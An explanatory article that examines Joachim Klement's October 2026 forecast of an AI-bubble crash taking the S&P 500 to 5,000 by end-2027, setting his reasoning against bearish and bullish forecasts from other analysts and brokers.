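# Joachim Klement's October 2026 forecast of an AI-led stock market crash

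## What Klement forecast, and when

Joachim Klement is an investment strategist at Panmure Liberum, an investment bank in London. On October 5, 2026, the bank published a forecast that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies' shares, would fall by more than a third, from above 7,700 points to 5,000 at the end of 2027. In an interview published a few days later, Klement linked the fall to artificial intelligence, saying that he regards the boom in AI shares as a bubble and expects it to burst in 2027 or 2028. Several other brokers were forecasting further gains at the time.

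### Klement and Panmure Liberum

Klement started out at the Swiss bank UBS more than twenty years ago and now heads market strategy at Panmure Liberum, according to *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点* (卞, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October interview. He writes a newsletter, Klement on Investing, and works with a colleague, Francisca Reis, on notes to Panmure Liberum's clients. In a November note, reported in *AI bubble about to burst, Panmure Liberum tells investors* (Young, 2026), the two describe their readers as mostly equity fund managers. These managers' job is to hold shares, so they cannot put everything into cash, and a crash forecast is useful to them mainly as a guide to which shares to hold and when to switch.

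Panmure Liberum was formed in May 2024, when Panmure Gordon, which dates from 1876, merged with Liberum. It describes itself as the largest adviser to UK-quoted companies. It also publishes research on shares, sells shares to institutional investors and carries out trades for them. A bank that advises British companies has some interest in steering investors towards British shares, so its predictions of trouble on the American market call for a little caution. But the October forecast was for British shares to fall too.

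### The market terms

An index combines the prices of many shares into one number. Bigger companies count for more in the S&P 500, so a slump in a few very large technology firms can pull the index down while most of its members hold steady. The STOXX 600 covers Europe, and the FTSE 100 covers the largest companies on the London market. Index levels are given in points, but investors watch the percentage change because points mean little by themselves. A bull market is a long rise in prices. A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low, however large.

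Strategists at banks and brokers publish year-end targets, which are forecasts of an index's level at the end of a given year. These targets don't specify how the index will move before then.

A stock index's level equals yearly profit per share times the price-earnings multiple, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of that profit. For example, if profits are 300 and the multiple is 25, the index stands at 7,500. If profits hold and the multiple drops to 17, the index falls to 5,100. It falls to about the same level, 4,995, if the multiple drops only to 18.5 but profits also slip by a tenth, to 270. A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what future profits can justify, which later reverses. Since nobody knows future profits, people can disagree in good faith about whether they are in a bubble until it is over.

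In the AI trade, investors buy shares in chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre builders and their suppliers because they expect these companies to gain from AI. The hyperscalers, which run cloud computing at the largest scale, are central to the trade. They are mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and many analysts add Oracle. The trade also includes neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to rent out AI computing power.

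Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The research arm Bloomberg Intelligence, whose estimate 卞 cites, puts the hyperscalers' data-centre capex for 2026 at as much as $713 billion, more than double the year before. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate, minus capex. A company that generates $100 billion from its operations and spends $80 billion on data centres has $20 billion left for dividends, share purchases or savings. If it spends $110 billion instead, its free cash flow is minus $10 billion, and it has to borrow, draw on its savings or issue shares. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time in the company's history.

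Borrowing costs depend on bond yields. A bond is a tradable loan, and its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at its current price. When a bond that pays $5 a year sells for $100, the yield is 5%. If the price drops to $90, the same $5 is a return of about 5.6%, before counting the gain when the borrower repays the full $100. Anyone issuing a new bond must then offer a similar return, so when bond prices fall, yields rise and borrowing becomes more expensive. Central banks such as the US Federal Reserve influence yields through the short-term interest rates they set.

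The last term, the 200-day moving average, is the index's average closing level over the last 200 trading days, or roughly nine and a half months. Investors use it as a rough line between rising and falling markets. In a rising market the average is below the current level, so the index has to fall some way before it crosses the average. A crossing can therefore confirm that a fall is under way, but it cannot be used to predict one.

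### From 8,300 to 5,000

At the start of the year, Klement was not yet forecasting a crash. In an article that the Australian site Firstlinks republished in February, Klement (2026) named GameStop and Yahoo as two possible precedents for AI shares and wrote that he did not know which they would follow.

卞 reports that in mid-September Klement's target for the end of 2027 was still 8,300, about 7.5% above the early October level. This figure rests on that one article; Reuters did not mention an earlier target when it covered the new one. If the figure is right, Klement cut his target by 3,300 points, or 40%, in about three weeks, moving directly from forecasting a modest rise to forecasting one of the worst falls in decades.

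Panmure Liberum published its new forecasts on Monday, October 5. Reuters' *Panmure Liberum forecasts S&P 500 falling to 5,000* (2026) gives the bank's end-2027 targets as 5,000 for the S&P 500, 430 for the STOXX 600 and 8,260 for the FTSE 100. According to 卞, the STOXX 600 target was more than 30% below the market, and Reuters described both that target and the FTSE 100 one as markedly below current levels. Klement was predicting a broad fall, with the largest or nearly the largest drop in the United States.

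Press reports give two sizes for the American fall, "more than 35%" and 36%. They describe the same target from slightly different starting points. Reuters measured from the last close, 7,722.72:

5,000 ÷ 7,722.72 = 0.647, a fall of 35.3%.

A 36% fall to the same target implies a starting level near 7,810 (5,000 ÷ 0.64 = 7,812.5), or anywhere from about 7,750 to 7,875 if the percentage was rounded. A rise of around 1% in the index between the two reports would explain the difference without any change in the forecast.

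The S&P 500 had gained 12.8% in 2026 by the time of the Reuters story, so it began the year near 6,850. A close of 5,000 would leave it 27% below that level. The index would then have to rise 54% to return to 7,722.72.

Klement forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 5,000. The brokers that Reuters contrasted with Panmure Liberum expected it to end 2026 at 8,000 or more. Both targets could be right because they are for dates a year apart, which the usual comparison overlooks. Klement's forecast conflicts with the brokers' view of 2027, since they also expected the bull market to continue into that year.

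Klement has since described his record as more continuous than these dates suggest. "We have consistently warned of an AI bubble since May," he and Reis wrote in the November note that Young reported, adding that they had "become more bearish since September". This is consistent with a September target of 8,300, since a strategist may believe that prices are too high relative to profits and still expect them to climb for another year, as they often do late in a boom. But calling something a bubble commits a forecaster to much less than naming a level and a date, and on the evidence available Klement named them only in October. 卞 counts him among the first to predict the end of the current bull market, which is fair only if the warnings from May count as predictions of its end.

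### One day for the target, two years for the burst

In the interview, reported on October 8, Klement added that the AI bubble would most likely burst in 2027 or 2028. He thought this could cause the worst market crash since the global financial crisis of 2008. He reasoned that the hyperscalers had nearly used up their free cash flow just as debt was becoming expensive.

This is a looser claim than the target. The 5,000 belongs to the last trading day of 2027, while the burst may come at any time in a window that stays open until the end of 2028. The two can come apart in several ways:

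- The bubble bursts in mid-2028. Klement's base case is then correct and his target badly wrong, since the index might well have closed 2027 above 8,000.
- The burst starts in the last months of 2027, and by the end of December the index has covered only part of the distance.
- The index does reach 5,000 by the end of 2027, but because of a recession or an energy shock, with spending on AI still growing. The number would be right and the explanation wrong.
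- Prices break before 2027 begins. He would have been right about the bubble and too cautious about the date, and the target could still come good.

Klement's target of 5,000 for the end of 2027 is hard to interpret because his window for the burst covers both 2027 and 2028. Suppose, for illustration, that the burst is equally likely in either year, and that the index ends 2027 at 5,000 if the burst comes that year and at the old target of 8,300 if it does not. The average of the two outcomes is 6,650. A target of 5,000 therefore fits the base case only if Klement thinks the burst is much more likely in 2027 than in 2028, or if he means 5,000 as the level to expect if the burst comes in 2027. Neither Reuters nor 卞 reports any probabilities from him, so it is unclear which he meant.

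Klement's target can be checked at the end of 2027, but his larger claim may still be unresolved then. If the index is still high, he could reasonably say that his base case has another year to run, and his critics could just as reasonably say that he missed his published target.

### What he told clients to do

Despite his forecast, Klement did not recommend selling in October and conceded that he might be too early, 卞 reports. He told clients to draw up contingency plans and choose timing tools that would help them recognise the start of a crash. The first tool he recommended was the 200-day moving average. Once the S&P 500 falls below it, he said, investors should turn fully defensive by moving into food, tobacco and pharmaceutical companies, whose sales hold up in bad times. He did so himself in November, when the index fell below the average.

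A client who followed this advice to the letter in October would have changed nothing in the portfolio. Clients could use the 5,000 figure to judge how much they stood to lose and the moving average to decide when to act. A fund manager could adopt the moving-average rule while doubting the 5,000 figure, and many investors who have never heard of Klement use some version of the rule. The rule also protected Klement. If shares had kept rising for another year, his clients would have stayed invested and shared in the gains, and his error would mostly have hurt his reputation.

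### The conditions

Klement told Reuters that "if we keep seeing higher bond yields and interest rates," the end of the bull market "may be closer than many investors think". The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had both raised rates in September to hold down inflation, and he said further increases by the Fed and the Bank of England could end the bull market sooner.

It is unclear how much of the forecast depends on rising yields. Klement said only that the end may come sooner if yields keep rising. This does not imply that the forecast would lapse if yields levelled off, and in the press accounts he named no level of yields at which he would withdraw it. He attached no condition to the target of 5,000. He probably expected yields to keep rising and based the target partly on that. If so, a lasting fall in yields would remove one of the reasons for the target without disproving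 the rest.

Klement also acknowledged in October that strong earnings growth and resilient economic data were still supporting shares. In the interview he complained that investors were looking only at company profits, especially those of technology firms, and would ignore bad news about the economy or credit as long as the story of AI profits held. This implies that the fall he predicts requires something to go wrong with profits or with investors' belief in them. He said this could happen during the reporting season for the third quarter of 2026, which was about to start, or when companies published their 2027 outlooks early in the new year.

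## The case for a crash in 2027 or 2028

Klement's argument starts with the hyperscalers, which he thinks are running out of cash just as debt becomes expensive. The press accounts give only some of the steps from there to an S&P 500 at 5,000, as do the English extracts from the October interview in *New warning on AI stock crash* (Mark, 2026).

### The chain of causes

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

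1. Data-centre spending absorbs the cash that the hyperscalers' businesses generate. Klement says so directly.
2. They must therefore borrow to keep building. He implies this, since the cost of debt would hardly matter to companies that could pay from their own cash.
3. Inflation pushes up interest rates and makes borrowing more expensive. 卞 names stubborn inflation and the cost of financing AI projects as the worries behind Klement's change of view between September and October.
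4. Expensive debt slows the growth of spending. In a June column for Reuters, Klement, in *What if the AI boom goes into reverse*, wrote that growth "will stall at some point", but he did not give debt as the reason. The connection is a reconstruction.
5. Chipmakers and other suppliers earn less than investors expected. This step is a reconstruction too.
6. Shares lose their main support, the story of AI profits. It is an inference, though a natural one, that investors would stop ignoring other bad news once those profits disappointed.

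A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished argues for the two reconstructed steps. It says that growth depends on how much investment increases each year rather than on its level, and that the increase in 2026 will almost certainly be the largest. There are too few construction workers, power stations and chip factories to match it in 2027, and the hyperscalers probably lack the cash as well. Suppliers' sales would then grow more slowly, and the wide profit margins they enjoyed during the shortage would shrink. The column predicts that the bubble will burst before the end of 2027. If this is right, Klement's conclusion has more support than his own reasoning gives it, since spending would slow even if the hyperscalers could borrow cheaply.

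Klement expects shares to fall so far because they are so expensive. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a July blog post, quotes a note in which he and Reis use the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which divides the index by its average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years. The post gives the ratio as 41.0, compared with 32.6 in 1929 and 44.2 in 2000. Profits were fairly close to their long-run trend in 1929 and 2000. The two strategists wrote that profits are now far above trend, and that correcting for this would raise the ratio to 67.6, higher than at any time in US history.

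That correction implies that profits at trend would be about 39% lower (41.0 ÷ 67.6 = 0.61). Some of the rise in profits may well last, because software and chip-design companies tend to keep more of each dollar of sales than the manufacturers that once dominated the index. But even a partial return to trend would remove much of the support for current prices.

### Why slower growth could be enough

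Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In his note of October 22, which 董 reports in detail in *AI崩盘终极推演*, he says the AI spending boom will most likely end in early 2028. He forecasts that the S&P 500 will then fall by 30%, with technology shares down 40% and the rest of the market down about 20%. These figures are roughly consistent, because technology makes up about 40% of the American market and the two falls therefore combine to 28%.

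Perkins modelled the effects of a collapse in AI spending, and 东方财富网's *AI泡沫破裂有多恐怖？* (2026) calls his note a scenario analysis. His 30% is what he expects if the collapse comes, whereas Klement's 5,000 is a published target. Perkins also advised against betting on a fall in US technology shares yet, in case the boom had years left to run.

His main point is that one company's capital expenditure is another company's revenue. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Microsoft records an investment and Nvidia records a sale. Revenue inside the AI sector can therefore keep growing as long as the hyperscalers keep raising their spending, even if customers outside the sector pay little. Perkins calls this capex recycling, and he sees almost no increase in the share of revenue from ordinary consumers and businesses.

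Slower growth in spending can therefore cause trouble even if spending keeps rising. According to Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, the hyperscalers will spend about $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and an estimated $1 trillion or more in 2027. At $1 trillion, spending growth would drop from 100% to 25%. Suppose a supplier earns $10 a share and trades at 40 times that, or $400, because investors expect its profits to double. If its profits rise by only 25%, to $12.50 a share, and investors now pay only 25 times profits, its share price falls 22%, to $312.50, despite the higher profits.

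Perkins calls this the "second derivative problem", after the mathematical term for the rate at which growth speeds up or slows down. He compares it with the American mortgage crisis, which began when house prices stopped rising quickly. Many subprime borrowers could repay an old loan only by taking out a new one against a house that had risen in value. According to an essay quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, missed payments were already increasing in 2006, when house prices were still going up.

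AI laboratories such as OpenAI are in a comparable position, in Perkins's view. They sign long contracts for computing power, and data-centre owners borrow against those contracts. The laboratories make no profit, so they can pay only by raising more money from investors. The essay in *Portents Of Doom* adds that each new valuation of OpenAI had been between 1.67 and 1.91 times the previous one, until its reported plans for a stock-market listing implied a valuation only about 1.23 times the last. This is the kind of slowdown Perkins has in mind, although a single smaller increase proves little and OpenAI's value was still rising.

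He lists six possible triggers and thinks any one of them could be enough: disappointing revenue, credit trouble, rising accounting charges, stock-market listings that expose the laboratories' finances, a glut of chips, and a political or security backlash. Only the accounting charges come with a rough timetable. Companies spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, starting when it opens, so profits look better during construction than afterwards. Perkins argues that the industry's accounts could change fundamentally within twelve months as more sites open. This is a reason to expect weaker profits in the next few years, but not specifically in early 2028.

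### Other bearish forecasts

The consultancy Capital Economics had been predicting a burst in 2027 for months before Klement did. It gave that year in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*), and by June it expected a final surge in prices before the burst (Fortune, 2026). In September its senior markets economist, James Reilly, repeated the forecast, saying the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,250 and then drop 21%, to 6,500, by the end of 2027. His evidence was that valuations and expected profit growth were close to their dotcom peaks, a few companies dominated the index, the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow looked set to turn negative in 2027, and companies were issuing large numbers of new shares (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash*).

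By November, Capital Economics expected the index to end 2027 about 17% below its early October peak. Randall (2026) reported in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time* that the index first closed above that level on October 6. A 17% fall from a peak near 7,830 is about 6,500, so the target had barely moved. The predicted fall was smaller than before because the surge to 8,250 had not come. A drop to 6,500 from 7,723, the level from which Reuters measured Klement's forecast, is 16%, less than half of his 35%.

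Two famous investors gave warnings at about the same time. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told a conference in Singapore on October 7 that AI was a "classic bubble" and was close to the point where rising interest rates cause such bubbles to burst, according to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). He also described a pressure that Klement leaves out. People who are rich on paper have to sell assets to get cash, perhaps to pay a wealth tax, and if enough of them sell, prices fall.

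Michael Burry, who made his name by betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had been blunter. In May he called the market "the scene of the bloody car crash, minutes before it happens", in a remark Robertson quotes. According to a late-September headline on the Chinese site that later published 董's report, he expected the bubble to burst sooner than others did and was replacing his short positions with put options. These pay out if a price falls far enough before a set date, so an investor who holds them can still lose money if the fall comes too late.

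The number of warnings is weak evidence, since these people all used much the same data. There had been plenty of earlier warnings too. Fortune wrote in August that the bubble "was supposed to pop in 2025". The differences between the causes they cite are more interesting. Klement and Dalio put most weight on the cost of borrowing, so a lasting fall in interest rates would weaken their case. It would weaken Perkins's case much less, because cheaper loans don't bring in outside customers.

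### What 5,000 requires

Many combinations of profits and multiple would put the S&P 500 at 5,000. For example, profits could fall by 15% and the multiple by 24%:

7,723 × 0.85 × 0.76 = 4,989.

A rough estimate converts these percentages into levels. In May the ten largest companies made up 41% of the index's value but earned only 34% of its profits, according to Fortune (2026), so their multiple was about 1.2 times that of the whole index. Most of the ten are technology companies, and Perkins puts the multiple of American technology shares at about 30. That suggests an index multiple of around 25 and profits of about 309 per share. The estimate is close enough to show the scale, though it combines figures from different months and is not the analysts' consensus. In the example, profits would drop from 309 to 263 and the multiple from 25 to 19.

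| Change in profits | Profit per share | Multiple that gives 5,000 | Fall in the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | 340 | 14.7 | 41% |
| None | 309 | 16.2 | 35% |
| Down 15% | 263 | 19.0 | 24% |
| Down 30% | 216 | 23.1 | 8% |

Klement's target of 5,000 is much easier to believe if profits fall, because reaching it while profits keep growing would take an extreme drop in what investors are willing to pay for each dollar of profit.

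Analysts' usual optimism would not produce such a fall. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, calculated that since 1985 analysts have predicted profit growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, while actual growth has been nearer 7%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports his figures in *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*. Over two years, that gap would leave profits about 10% below the forecasts but still 14% above where they started. Shareholders would be disappointed, and the multiple would probably come down.

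Some current profits are also fragile because they come from outside companies' normal operations. In the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of such gains, much of it paper gains on investments that are hard to sell. Baolian Wang, cited in *Portents Of Doom*, estimates that these gains raised the whole index's profits for the quarter by about 12%. If they stopped, reported profits would fall by about a tenth even if no company sold less. If OpenAI then raised money at a lower price than before, its shareholders would have to report losses. A 15% fall in reported profits is therefore more likely than it sounds, although analysts who leave out one-off gains would see a smaller decline.

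### The weight of ten companies

Concentration makes a large fall in the index easier to imagine, because it can start with so few companies, but 5,000 would still be hard to reach. With the ten largest companies at 41% of the index, a 20% fall in all the others would take 11.8 percentage points off the index (0.59 × 20). For the index to drop by 36%, the ten would have to take off the remaining 24.2 points, which means falling by 59% (24.2 ÷ 0.41).

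If the other companies held steady, the ten would have to lose 88% of their value. If the others fell by 30%, the ten would have to lose 45%. Klement's target therefore requires heavy losses well beyond the AI trade, including among banks, retailers and drug companies. If investors valued the ten at the same multiple as the other companies, with profits unchanged, the index would fall by only about 11%, short of his target.

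The same calculation shows where Klement and Perkins disagree. In Perkins's scenario, technology makes up 40% of the market and loses 40%, while the rest loses 20%. Raising the technology loss to 60%, with everything else unchanged, would produce a 36% fall.

A spending slowdown alone would be unlikely to cause a 60% loss across the biggest technology companies, because the group includes both the companies doing the spending and those receiving it. When Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta cut back, Nvidia loses sales, but the other four keep more cash. Those four would also suffer if their AI customers could no longer pay for cloud computing. Still, Perkins himself expects their balance sheets to be strong enough for them to survive, and he sees the neoclouds, Oracle and the independent laboratories as the most vulnerable.

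### Must a slowdown become a crash?

The first steps of Klement's chain are the best supported. Alphabet's free cash flow has turned negative, and the hyperscalers are already borrowing. The claim that expensive debt will restrain them is less well supported. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in its 2026 annual report that the investment race may partly reflect a belief that only a few companies will dominate AI. A company that believes this may keep borrowing at rates that would otherwise deter it, because it considers losing the race worse than paying the interest.

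The weakest step in the argument is from slower spending to a crash. Investors already expect a slowdown, so only a sharper one would surprise them. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts that data-centre spending will grow less quickly in 2027, and many forecasts of technology profits rest on that outlook, as 卞 notes. Technology shares have also become cheaper, at about 30 times profits, down from 40 a year earlier, on Perkins's figures. At the dotcom peak the multiple was between 70 and 75. Sales by the AI laboratories have been growing very quickly, and Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* treats this growth as the support for the whole chain of data centres and chips. If businesses keep adopting AI quickly, outside revenue could replace some of the recycled spending before the slowdown does much harm.

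Suppliers' profits could still fall even if companies don't cut their data-centre plans. New chip factories will open from 2028, and in *AI Equities*, Continuum Economics expects them to ease the shortage that has let chipmakers charge so much. Lower prices would hurt the most profitable part of the AI trade at about the time Perkins expects the break.

Klement's June column offers a way to judge how deep the fall might be, because he modelled three endings to the boom:

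- Technology investment drops 4.5% and then recovers. US shares fall by around 15%.
- Investment drops 6% and brings on a recession. US shares fall by more than 20%.
- The dotcom bust repeats itself. Shares could fall by more than 50%.

Investment shrinks even in the mildest of the three, so the models do not show that slower growth is enough for a crash. A fall to 5,000 would be between his figures for an ordinary recession and a full bust. His historical cases do not clearly point to the severe end. Technology investment fell by 5% after the booms that ended in 1962 and 1969, and by 18.6% over two years after the dotcom boom. Klement must have changed his estimates after June, since in the column he expected European shares to fall further than American ones, while his October targets had the US falling about as far as the STOXX 600 or further. In late November he kept the 5,000 target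 and, according to Edwards (2026) in *Global stocks move upward despite shock warning from Panmure Liberum*, spoke of "more than 30% drawdown risk". A 30% fall from the October peak would leave the index near 5,500.

Vicky Redwood, the chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, accepts most of Klement's reasoning but does not expect a crash as large as the one he forecasts. She thinks AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028, and her firm's 6,500 target already allows for that. Ma reports that she expects the hyperscalers to keep replacing old equipment and perhaps to spread their cuts over several years. In December 2025, Bank of America analysts warned of something milder still, an "air pocket", Fortune (2025) reported.

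The bearish case is therefore much stronger for a fall of 15% to 20% than for one of 36%. A slowdown, or even a moderate cut in spending, could cause the smaller fall by itself. The larger fall would require a further shock, such as AI laboratories losing access to new money and defaulting on their contracts, or a recession dragging down companies that have little to do with AI.

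## The case for further gains

In September 2026, shortly before Klement published his S&P 500 target of 5,000, strategists led by Bhanu Baweja at the Swiss bank UBS forecast that the index would end 2026 at 8,100 and 2027 at 8,900. According to 董, they argued that the rally in AI shares was spreading because AI spending was increasingly turning into profits for industrial companies, health care, utilities and finance. They expected the STOXX 600 to end 2027 at 760, against Klement's 430. They still told clients to buy more protection against economic risks they thought investors were underestimating.

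Several other firms expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,000 or more by the end of 2026. JPMorgan raised its target to 8,000 in August, according to 财联社's *瑞银上调标普500指数年末目标至8100点，预计企业盈利前景进一步改善* (2026). It expected cloud companies to ease doubts about their spending by turning a large backlog of orders into revenue. UBS's wealth-management arm, which makes its own forecasts, raised its target to 8,100. These targets are now almost certainly too high, because the index closed at 7,297.07 on December 4 and would have to gain 9.6% in under four weeks to reach 8,000. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKET CALL*, expects 7,500. But most of the optimists' reasons concern profits in 2027 and beyond, so a bad November does not refute them.

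### Multiples below those of 2000

Optimists mainly argue that profits have risen faster than share prices. They usually measure this with the forward multiple, which divides the S&P 500 index by the profit that analysts expect over the next twelve months. The multiple was 22.1 in January, according to *Earnings Insight* (2026), a regular report from the financial-data company FactSet. By November 5 it had dropped to 17.7, the lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Expected profits had grown 34% during the year while the index had risen only 7%, so the multiple was down by a fifth (1.07 ÷ 1.34 = 0.80).

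Falling share prices in early November explain only part of the fall in the S&P 500's valuation multiple. On October 21, about two weeks after the market's peak, the multiple was already down 13.5% for the year while the index was up 13.3%, according to Yardeni Research figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026).

A multiple of 17.7 is below the ten-year average of 19.1 and close to the fifteen-year average of 17.6, so the market as a whole was priced about normally. The contrast with 2000 is greatest in technology. On Perkins's figures, technology companies' multiple today is about 30, less than half its level at the dotcom peak.

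By contrast, the cyclically adjusted ratio that Klement uses was 41.0 in July, close to its level in 2000. It is based on average profits over the past ten years rather than a forecast. Dividing 41.0 by the forward multiple of 17.7 implies that analysts expect profits about 2.3 times that average, though the two figures are a few months apart. The forward multiple is the better guide if the recent jump in profits lasts, but Klement's ratio is better if it reverses.

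### Spending that companies could stop

The optimists also point out that the biggest AI spenders have very profitable older businesses. If data centres disappoint, these companies can build fewer and keep the cash. Steve Chiavarone, chief investment officer for equities at the fund manager Federated Hermes, thinks a small cut in spending would help shares. He argues in *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) that it would "give cash flows time to catch up" and ease inflation. His target for the index is 10,000, the highest of all.

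A company that cut its capex would improve its free cash flow at once. Alphabet generated $165 billion from its operations in 2025, before capex. But the company would still have to charge the cost of its existing data centres against profits for years, and its suppliers would lose sales and profits immediately. A cut would therefore make the spenders safer but lower the total profits of the S&P 500, and brokers base their targets on profits. This makes the argument a good answer to fears that the largest companies might fail, but a weaker one to fears that the index will fall.

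Dylan Patel, chief executive of the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, sees no need for a cut. Phillips reports in *Semianalysis CEO* that Patel predicted Google's free cash flow would drop to about zero and regarded this as good news. Patel thinks Google and Amazon have the best record in history of investing shareholders' money and understand the technology better than Wall Street does.

This logic is sound up to a point, because free cash flow alone doesn't show whether an investment is good or bad. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that last five years. If they bring in $30 a year after running costs, the return is about 15% a year, but if they bring in only $18, the company gets back just $90. In both cases, the $100 comes out of free cash flow in the year of purchase. Spending everything on computing power can therefore be wise while it is scarce and customers pay well for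 it. But Patel's evidence is mostly the managers' past record, and no company has invested on this scale before.

Owen Lamont, the portfolio manager whose figures on analysts' optimism appeared above, calls the spending a "rational gamble". In *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he compares it with drilling for oil or laying railway track, where companies often build too much without any mania. That defends the managers' judgement, but shareholders can still lose a great deal.

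In *7 AI stocks for a boom that isn't over* (Erlichman, 2026), Jim Thorne, chief market strategist at the Canadian wealth manager Wellington-Altus, says he expects the boom to run until 2031, when a US tax break expires. Until then, companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. This is a small incentive, because it mostly lets companies save the same tax sooner. At a tax rate of 21%, a $100 purchase saves $21 immediately. Spread over five years, the same saving is worth about $19 today at an interest rate of 5%. A gain of about $2 per $100 spent is unlikely to keep companies building if they lack customers. Thorne's stronger argument is that businesses have barely begun to use AI. He says it is still in its "MS-DOS phase", a reference to the text-based system that personal computers ran in the 1980s.

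### The third-quarter results

Klement had named the third-quarter reporting season as a moment when the story of AI profits might falter, but total profits were very strong. In mid-November, when 90.8% of companies had reported, S&P 500 profits were on track to grow 28.9% (Prior, 2026, *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth*). Later FactSet figures show growth of 27.0% at the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) and 34.7% at the other 493 companies (樊, 2026, *从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493*). FactSet's October estimates imply that the seven earned about 24% of the index's profits a year earlier, which would put growth for the whole index at about 33%.

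The seven companies' combined profits nevertheless came in 4.9% below forecast. At the end of September, analysts had expected them to grow 33.6%. It was the first quarter since the end of 2022 in which their profits grew more slowly than those of the rest of the index. The index as a whole beat forecasts by 3.5%, but companies usually beat them. The average margin over the past five years was 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

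Baweja's team had predicted the faster growth outside the seven. But the 493 include the memory-chip maker Micron, whose profits depend heavily on data centres. In October the data company LSEG expected the index's profits to grow by 30.7%, with Micron and Nvidia supplying nearly 35% of that growth and Micron alone contributing 5.79 percentage points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast*). FactSet's estimate at the time was 29% with the two chipmakers and 20% without them (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look*).

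Growth of 20% would still be excellent, although some of it came from comparison with a weak quarter a year earlier. FactSet notes that Meta took a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so its profits were bound to look much better a year later. Boeing and the telecoms company EchoStar also had large charges that quarter. In October, FactSet estimated profit growth of only 7.5% for the seven excluding Nvidia and Meta.

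The results therefore support UBS's view that profits are spreading to more companies, but they do not show that those profits are independent of AI spending. Most companies will give their 2027 outlooks early in the new year. Until then, the best guide is analysts' estimates, which *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) puts at growth of about 16%, down from about 34% in 2026.

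### Will the profits last?

If companies earn their profits from other companies' AI spending, those profits will fall when the spending does, and today's low multiple will prove misleading. Micron is the clearest example. Memory chips have a long history of boom and bust, and a chipmaker's shares often look cheapest near the top of the cycle, when its profits are highest. Thorne believes that Micron has escaped this cycle and compares it with Apple, whose shares were cheap for years before investors changed their minds.

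On LSEG's October estimates, the one-year increase in profits at Micron and Nvidia equals about 8% of all S&P 500 profits for the quarter (0.35 × 30.7 ÷ 130.7). If the two companies' profits fell back to their level of a year earlier, the index would lose that 8%, before counting any decline at other suppliers. A 15% loss of expected profits would raise the forward multiple from 17.7 to 20.8, and a 25% loss would raise it to 23.6, higher than in January.

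Some of the gains in UBS's four sectors would probably last and others would be temporary. An industrial company that sells cooling equipment, a utility that powers data centres and a bank that arranges loans for them all depend on continued data-centre construction, but a drug company that develops medicines faster with AI would keep that gain if construction stopped.

Lamont's figures give another reason for doubt. By June, analysts expected S&P 500 profits to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, compared with 18.6% at the peak in 2000. On this measure, analysts were more optimistic than in the dotcom bubble, even though multiples are lower. Over five years, growth of 20.2% a year would multiply profits by 2.5, compared with 1.4 at the historical rate of 7%. Lichtenberg reports that Lamont draws on research by Pedro Bordalo and three other economists, who found that investors tend to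 project good profits too far into the future. Lamont expects shareholders to be disappointed over the next five years, but he has not called the market a bubble.

The optimists' 2027 targets depend on one more year of growth at about 16%, not on five years at 20%. Analysts have also been too cautious lately. In January, according to FactSet, they expected 2026 profits to grow 22.8% at the big seven and 12.1% at the other companies, but growth for the whole index is now heading for about 34%. Investors already seem to doubt the forecasts, since the multiple has fallen while analysts raised their estimates. Ro thinks the lower multiple suggests that prices already reflect many of the worries.

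This reply is convincing for 2027 but much less so for 2028. One year of accurate forecasts is little help in predicting when a boom will end, and current orders can support suppliers' profits for several quarters after the outlook has worsened.

### Targets after the November fall

The big brokers still expected gains in 2027 after the fall in November. On December 1, the eleven brokers in BNN Bloomberg's *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) had an average target of 8,591 for the index, 17% above the last close of 7,344.73.

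| House | End-2027 target | Profit per share, 2027 | Target ÷ profit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 7,800 | $420 | 18.6 | Nov 24 |
| RBC | 8,050 | $429 | 18.8 | Nov 23 |
| JPMorgan | 8,200 | $430 | 19.1 | Nov 24 |
| Wells Fargo | 8,200 | $425 | 19.3 | Nov 16 |
| Citi | 8,300 | $415 | 20.0 | Dec 2 |
| Société Générale | 8,500 | $400 | 21.3 | Nov 20 |
| Barclays | 8,700 | $434 | 20.0 | Nov 16 |
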